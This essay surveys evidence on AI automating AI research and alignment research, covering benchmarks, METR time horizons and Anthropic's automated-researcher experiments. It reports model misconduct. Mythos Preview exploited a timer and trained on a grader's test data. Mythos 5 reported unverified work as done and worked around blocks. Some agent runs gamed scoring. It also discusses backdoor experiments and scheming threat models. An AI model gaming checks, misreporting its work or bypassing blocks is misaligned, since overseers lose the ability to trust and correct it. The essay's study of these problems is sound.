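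These tasks are a reasonable sample of engineering work in AI research, but they include far less of the work of deciding what to investigate. For example, somebody had already decided that the 41 bugs were worth fixing. OpenAI notes that success at small-scale training does not show that a model can design and run the largest training projects, where one bad decision can waste months of computing.

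### Matching the experts

Models now do very well on many of these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model made a piece of code run 399 times faster on one task. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model missed Anthropic's highest threshold on only one task, writing a compiler for a new programming language, where it passed 77.2% of the complex tests and needed 90%. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time more efficiently than the best human attempts on *TasteVal*.

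Some high scores came from cheating. In one task, Mythos Preview exploited a timer that covered only part of the program by moving the work outside that part. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic discarded these runs, but researchers can discard only the runs in which they detect cheating. Ordinary errors also affect scores. When Anthropic reran one task in June on a fixed type of processor, Claude Opus 4.7's result rose by 46%, because the earlier score had depended on whichever hardware the model was given.

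A larger problem is that Anthropic designed these tasks to rule abilities out. Failure was informative because a model that can't speed up a short program is very unlikely to replace a team of researchers. But the check is easy, so passing it doesn't show that a model could replace them.

### Task length and messier work

METR's best-known attempt to look beyond individual scores measures how long a task a model can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took them from a few seconds to many hours. They then gave the tasks to models and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

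P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's "time horizon", the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%. The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about an hour, so it would fail about half the tasks that take a person an hour, and more of the longer ones. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model could work unsupervised for an hour, or that it needed an hour to do such tasks.

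Between 2019 and early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because the model succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.

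If research differed from these tasks only in length, a few more doublings would cover it. Kwa and colleagues tested whether other differences matter by scoring the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone and the lack of an automatic score. Models did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they had improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which suggests that messiness delays success rather than preventing it.

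However, the tasks covered only the tidy end of the scale. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas the team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A trend among tasks scoring 0 to 8 is weak evidence about tasks that score 12.

METR has since tested messier work directly. Its assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, used three tests. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than the public models in a race to train a small language model under tight limits, although METR thought its training might have targeted similar tasks. It was still below expert level in an open-ended research task with a written report and in a test of judging arguments. METR thinks real AI research depends more on foresight and on creating one's own feedback than most tests do, because feedback is often scarce and expensive.

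So the work that benchmarks leave out does not look similar to the work they include, at least for mid-2026 models. Whether the omitted work is too minor to matter depends on how the parts of research combine.

### Combining the parts

Suppose a project takes a team 100 days. The researchers spend 80 days coding, running and analysing experiments, and 20 days choosing the experiments and deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days. The overall speed-up is

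1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

Even if the coding and analysis took no time at all, the other 20 days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 1/0.2 = 5. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. Halving those 20 days would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5.6, whereas making the coding and analysis a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise it to only 4.8.

The calculation assumes that both parts succeed. Errors can also build up over a project with many steps. If a project requires five tasks in a row and a model has a 50% chance of completing each, it will complete all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). With a reliable check after each task, the model can repeat the task until it passes, so the project takes ten attempts on average, two per task.

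#### Many cheap experiments

A defender of the argument can reply that the 20 days are not fixed. People choose experiments carefully because experiments are expensive, so if AI makes them cheap, a laboratory can try almost everything and keep what works.

This reply has some force because running more experiments can make up for a lower success rate. If a careful researcher's ideas work one time in five, a budget for 100 experiments would produce 20 good ideas. A careless model whose ideas work one time in 50 could also find 20 on the same budget if automation cut the cost of each experiment to a tenth, since it could then run 1,000 experiments.

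Suppose that the test of each idea is imperfect, passing every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. The researcher's 80 bad ideas then produce four false successes and the model's 980 produce 49, so fewer than a third of the model's 69 apparent successes are real. If the false successes are due to chance, testing all 69 again would leave only two or three false ones. If the test itself is flawed, for instance because it rewards a shortcut, repeating it won't help, and someone has to notice the flaw.

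Experiments that are easy to repeat can mislead, as a small example from Mythos Preview shows. After a user asked it to speed up some code, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly reruns of identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST", although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. Rerunning the code took so little effort that the model could keep doing it until a measurement came out low by chance.

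The reply often works in pure mathematics, because checking can be exact. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The rank measures how rich a curve's rational solutions are. But the searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so a person had chosen a promising place to look.

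Automation lowers the cost of writing code for AI research, but not the cost of chips. Anthropic points out in the Mythos Preview card that researchers have to test promising ideas at large scale, which takes a lot of computing power. The strategy of relying on cheap experiments therefore works much better for ideas that a laboratory can test on one chip than for ideas that only matter in the largest models.

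#### From productivity to progress

Anthropic has estimated how much productivity gains on individual tasks speed up research overall. In an April survey, its technical staff estimated that they were, on average, about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. The company calculated that its research was progressing less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.3. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their productivity.

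By autumn the estimates were higher. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

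The 1.9 figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. It is good evidence that AI is speeding up progress on the kind of work that benchmarks sample, but it cannot show whether the rest of research is speeding up.

### Open problems solved in 2026

The strongest evidence for automation comes from finished research. OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

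Solutions to more famous problems followed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November. The same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. The first solution is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second disproves a conjecture about how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a high-dimensional shape to another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model solved two open problems in black hole physics.

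A paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, also from November, is unusually clear about who did what. It solves a decades-old problem about minimum spanning trees (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network) by giving a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The three researchers write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they verified, simplified and clarified the work. This almost reverses the usual division of labour, in which the researcher has the idea and the assistant works out the details.

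Published successes don't show how often models fail, but a physics test provides some evidence. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Benchmarks can therefore underrate a model that is more reliable than the people who wrote the answers.

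#### Checkable answers and questions from people

In most of these cases the answer was unusually easy to check. Mathematicians can verify a proof line by line, and Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically, also verified OpenAI's disproof in optimization. Inexpensive attempts work best when a model can try many approaches and discard those that fail, as it can here. Companies can also train models on such problems by rewarding correct answers.

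But easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because a proof was just as easy to check in 1990 and mathematicians still did not find one. Nobody grades the intermediate choices in a long proof, such as which simpler claim to prove first or when to abandon an approach. A model that solves a problem experts had failed to solve for decades must be making many of these choices well or trying alternatives on an enormous scale. Either way, it is hard to maintain that AI can only do routine work.

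A more serious limit is that people posed the questions. Mathematicians had been trying for decades to find the best algorithm for spanning trees and agreed on what would count as a solution. The physics calculations were designed to be well defined. These successes are therefore very good evidence about solving problems but almost none about finding them.

This limit may matter little in mathematics for some time. Mathematicians have many open problems, and a model that could solve most of them would automate a great deal of their work without posing any new ones. Fields whose researchers disagree about which questions to ask, or can't tell whether they have answered them, would gain much less from the same abilities.

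### How developers decide

Before they release a model, AI companies assess how much AI research it could automate. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses a threshold if it could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate progress, for example by doubling its pace.

In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold. The model had passed nearly all the relevant task tests, so Anthropic based this conclusion mainly on its staff's extensive daily use of the model. It did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The officer responsible for the policy made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admits that the basis for the judgment is hard to convey, because the model is so good at tasks defined clearly enough to serve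 as tests.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Reported weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and research taste. The sample was small, and the company did not follow up with the respondents, though it suspects that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

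Two other, more concrete findings support the verdict. An outside group asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five key insights from unpublished machine-learning research. It found four, twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but it was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions. Staff also claimed early on that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

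#### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 in June and documented more failures. It searched 886 everyday uses of the model and found 41 in which the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, 16 in which it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and nine in which it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, an employee asked the model to monitor a new software release. It reported that all was well after checking for only one type of error, and later underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20.

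These failures are a good reason to supervise the model, but a weaker reason to think it could not replace people, because Anthropic gives no comparable figures for its own engineers, who presumably also declare things finished too early. The company's internal measures, which are more relevant to research judgment, indicated that AI was accelerating engineering much more than it was improving research decisions.

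In September, Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's results on CoBench instead of running the old tasks. In CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's past code, logs and messages and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. But Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. It is not obvious whether to trust the scores or the staff's judgment.

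The November assessment of Mythos 5.2 continued the pattern. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based this judgment on observations from September, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Mowshowitz (2026) criticized Anthropic's treatment of the subject in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he headed his comments on this part of the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

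There is some reason to doubt public statements about how much AI accelerates research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2x and considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

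#### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI relies more on task tests to assess GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 78.05% on OpenAI's debugging test, below the indicative threshold for a "High" ability to improve AI systems, and OpenAI concludes that research debugging is "not fully solved". Outsiders can follow this reasoning more easily than a judgment based on daily use. But a model could pass the threshold and still be poor at choosing experiments. The test will also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach 100%, as happened with Anthropic's older tasks.

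Daily use covers ambiguous work that no test includes, and experienced staff may notice weaknesses they could not write into a rubric. But their impressions are hard to check and can change for reasons unrelated to the model. The people making the final judgment also work for a company that wants to release the model. For now, the outside evaluators who saw the most private evidence broadly agree that models cannot yet replace research staff, but they disagree with Anthropic about how close the company is to its own warning signs.

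### Forecasts

People who follow the same evidence expect very different futures. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. The forecasters all agreed on this, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

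The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer, with a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

The dates 2027 and 2040 make the disagreement look larger than it is, because replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than automating all work. The probabilities for AI that surpasses experts are easier to compare, though the definitions still differ slightly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give at least 35% by the end of 2027. Erdil is substantially more sceptical, but still gives about 20% by the end of 2028, about two years from now.

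Which forecast is right depends largely on whether the present acceleration continues. If AI researchers' remaining work shrinks as models get better at it, each gain makes the next one easier, and the shorter forecast becomes more likely. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But if choosing large experiments and interpreting unclear results stay slow, then, as in the 100-day project, even much faster coding will speed up research only a little. If a company let AI choose its largest training runs by the end of 2027, that would be better evidence on this question than another perfect benchmark score.

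## Alignment research with a measurable goal

Some alignment problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that researchers can score a solution by an agreed measurement. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) can try 500 known jailbreaks before and after a change and count how many succeed. Deciding which kinds of misbehaviour to worry about in next year's models is not outcome-gradable, because nobody has a measurement that would settle the question.

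frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls these problems "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people can delegate them even to AI systems they do not trust, because anyone can measure how well the work was done. Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 to see how well AI does such work. Both used automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction.

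### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment used a problem that OpenAI researchers had posed in 2023. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. A future model might write a million lines of code that nobody can properly check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model that has to learn from it. Their procedure has three steps:

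1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its score on new questions is the weak score, *W*.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. Its score is *S*.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, *C*.

The large model could simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it may already know enough about the task to see past some of them, in which case *S* will be higher than *W*. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between *W* and *C* that the student covers:

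PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has gained 4.6 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student with a PGR of 0.97 has gained 19.4 points and answers 79.4% of questions correctly, not 97%. PGR becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If the ceiling were only 62%, a one-point error in the student's score would change its PGR by 0.5.

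In 2023, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. Results were much worse on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is close to the task Anthropic later gave its agents. Burns and colleagues point out that researchers can calculate the ceiling only if they have the correct answers, which they will not have for work that people cannot evaluate.

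### The April experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the PGR. The teacher and student models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had four billion.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared their findings on a forum. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted its student's predictions. Nobody told the agents what steps to follow. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

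Some of the methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and scored 0.68. Another kept only the half whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts, and scored 0.75. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

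The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would also have had only 112 hours. Because the agents could submit unlimited predictions, they could gradually fit their methods to the test questions, so tests on other data are better evidence that the methods work.

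Those results were mixed. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to judging answers to maths problems and computer code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but could not change the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the coding score of the best human-tuned method. The second scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

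The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own preferences, and corrects the labels accordingly. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to help much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two answers. There is no evidence so far that the agents' methods work at scale, though one failed attempt does not show that they cannot.

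### Ten alignment failures

In August Anthropic tested its agents on a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). The agents worked on small models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

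Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, propose a training method, and write a short paper on it before testing it. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

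The score resembles the PGR, but perfection is the ceiling. On each benchmark, it is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes. If a model answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, it has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score

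(0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.32

The ordinary average would be 0.43. If the method made no progress on one benchmark, its score would be zero regardless of its results on the others, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest one.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but this check was fairly weak. On all ten failures, the best method lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These drops passed because the samples were so small that a method would generally fail only if it lost more than about 11 to 13 points. The check could rule out a collapse in ability, but it could miss a loss of ten points, which a developer would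 also want to know about.

#### Tests the agents had not seen

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The one for prompt injection, for example, had the model use software tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure, and tested it in two more ways. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and it still reduced the misbehaviour. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three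 and five turns.

The Petri results are the stronger evidence, because nobody used them to choose the methods. They also suggest that the highest benchmark scores did not matter much. For prompt injection, the untrained model's average Petri rating was 8.7 (lower is safer). A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced it to 2.5, and the winning method reduced it to 2.1. For deception, the winner was no better than the method in the middle. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they do not know whether the benefit levels off.

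#### The 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people would think of better methods. They recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

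The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the six human proposals averaged 20%. The difference between the best methods was much smaller. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal.

Those two methods were also surprisingly similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly. The agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement, such as "the capital of Australia is Canberra", and the other a false one, such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney". The model had to agree with the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

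Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. If an agent's method damaged the model's other abilities, the agent could try to fix the problem in its next attempt, while a human idea with the same fault scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero, so some of the agents' lead may come from having many attempts to meet the rules.

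The agents' figure is also too high because it is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, but random error typically shifted each measured score by three points, the best would probably appear to close about 58%. Luck of this size would not explain a difference between 85% and 20%, but it could determine which score is higher when two are close.

A fairer trial would give researchers the same tools and let them improve their ideas over several days. They might do much better, and so might researchers from leading AI companies, who could have more time and resources. But they would cost more than agents. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips.

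#### A Claude model as the subject

Small open models are convenient for experiments, but Anthropic's own models matter more for its safety. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72%.

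This is more encouraging than April's attempt with Sonnet 4, but it does not mean that 2,400 examples could replace the full training. The agent worked directly to improve its Petri score on ten failures, and the comparison used the same ten. Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many kinds of behaviour that the comparison did not measure. The early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

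### What people had already supplied

By the time the agents started work in either experiment, people had made many of the decisions that a research project requires:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weaker teacher | Ten known failures, each defined as a specific behaviour |
| Metric | PGR | Share of the safety gap closed on three to five benchmarks |
| Data and models | Labelled datasets; two models with a large gap in ability | Benchmarks checked by hand; small models with room to improve |
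| Starting points | Four tuned methods with their code; vague research directions | A briefing on each benchmark and the model's current score |
| Safeguards | Hidden answers; tests on new datasets | Hidden benchmarks, capability checks, code review and audits |

Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem for the April experiment that was unusually suitable for automation. The researchers picked models small enough to train in under two hours and tried to remove patterns in the data that would give away the answers. Some runs in both experiments gamed the scoring, and the researchers excluded those runs.

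Preparing the August benchmarks took a lot of manual work. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the benchmark provoked the intended behaviour. They accepted three to five benchmarks for each of ten failures, so they read roughly 750 to 1,250 examples and as many responses, not counting those for the benchmarks they rejected.

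The safeguards also strongly affected which methods won. In a separate test, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version earned 48 points, but the researchers' rules excluded it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed earned about 22. Without the rule against excessive refusal, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful, but the winning model would have been less useful.

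### Vague directions and finished ideas

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether human guidance helps. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction and compared them with a team that had none. The agents with directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR, although the other team still reached almost three times the human baseline. In August, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

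But the kind of guidance differed. April's directions were intentionally vague. For example, one agent was to use tools for studying a model's inner workings, and another was to consider weighting some training examples more than others. The directions mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, particularly training the student on its own predictions.

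August's ideas were complete proposals, and the agents had to implement them faithfully before changing them. In the main comparison, all five agents on a team received the same idea, so it could not have increased the variety of their work. The ideas also may not have added much that the agents would have missed. For sycophancy and power seeking, an AI judge rated the human ideas about as novel as the agents' own winning methods. All the teams had also read a survey of the relevant research.

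A smaller finding from April fits this explanation. During development, Wen and colleagues gave the agents specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, and the agents did much worse than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work. An agent given a vague direction can run a quick test and change course, whereas one committed to a detailed plan may spend hours carrying it out.

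Starting with varied ideas was not enough to improve results when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. These teams began with the equivalent of about 3.7 equally used families of methods, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, all the teams were using the equivalent of about 1.3 families, and those with human ideas did no better than those without.

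The agents may have lost less by converging in August because the standard methods were already good. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, which they improved over many attempts. In April the best published method had reached only 0.23, so agents could lose more by staying close to familiar methods. This is only a plausible explanation, especially since the April result comes from one team of each kind. Researchers could test it by repeatedly running agents on the August problems with vague, distinct directions and requiring them to follow those directions for longer.

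### From finding ideas to designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is "moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals" (evaluations). Even if many cheap attempts partly make up for weak research judgment, a mistake in the evaluation can waste them all.

In the August study, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second. Teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress on the others. The agents solved the problem they were given, but it was much narrower than the one the researchers cared about.

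In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls designing benchmarks and metrics "often the hardest part" of empirical alignment research. He expects AI agents to be able to design and run experiments before they can do this part, which he groups with conceptual research. frmsaul similarly expects people to keep deciding which metrics are worth improving.

A little evidence suggests that agents can help with evaluations too. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes one case in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Its agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make the backdoor survive further training. They reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately, so the score could no longer measure improvement. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to find a better method. When the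 team repeated the run, the agents did much the same.

Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of its three case studies, and suggests that the agents did better work because they could no longer chase the score. Two runs of one task are weak evidence. But if agents could reliably notice that a test had become too easy and write a better one, people would have less evaluation work to do. They would still have to check that the new tests measured what they wanted, which Arcadia Impact found difficult because the agents' descriptions of their work became steadily harder to understand during the run.

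## Alignment research without a reliable check

Anthropic's agents could work on deception or prompt injection because people had turned each problem into a few scored benchmarks. Before a company releases a model, somebody also has to judge from all the evidence how likely the model is to be dangerous, and no benchmark measures that.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a solution meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. An example is deciding what a paper on today's models implies about next year's. Most tasks fall somewhere in between.

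Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but people can nearly always tell whether it is one. When a fuzzy task is hard to supervise, human judgment of the output is systematically wrong. Asking more judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a historical example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether filled space and carried light waves, because every other wave they knew needed something to travel through. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

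The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He points out that research on making models more capable includes many number-go-up tasks. Alignment research has fewer, and Carlsmith suspects that some of it is unusually hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences.

Leike agrees that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. In an April 2026 post, he gave this as the reason Anthropic had its first automated researchers study how a model can learn from a weaker teacher. Progress on that problem might let later agents work on fuzzier problems, where people can supervise them only weakly.

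Work that looks easy to check can also involve many judgement calls. Suppose an agent is red teaming a model, which means searching it for bad behaviour. The agent must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, how to interpret the model's responses and which results to report. Its code may run perfectly while it looks for the wrong thing. A reviewer can't check these choices separately from the rest of the work, because they affect every stage of the project.

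### From proxies to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for handing alignment research to AI gradually. An agent that people already trust helps them study its successor. If the evidence is good enough, they deploy the successor, which helps them study the next model, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the new model is to be dangerous.

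The danger that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a hidden objective. An agent that schemed might sabotage the research, but they set this possibility aside and argue that the plan could fail even with honest agents:

1. Researchers cannot directly measure whether an advanced model is aligned, so they measure proxies.
2. Judging what the proxies show about alignment is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.
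3. Both people and agents will therefore make mistakes that survive review.
4. In most fields later experience exposes such mistakes, but in alignment it may do so only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.
5. A company could therefore deploy a dangerous model while confident that it is safe.

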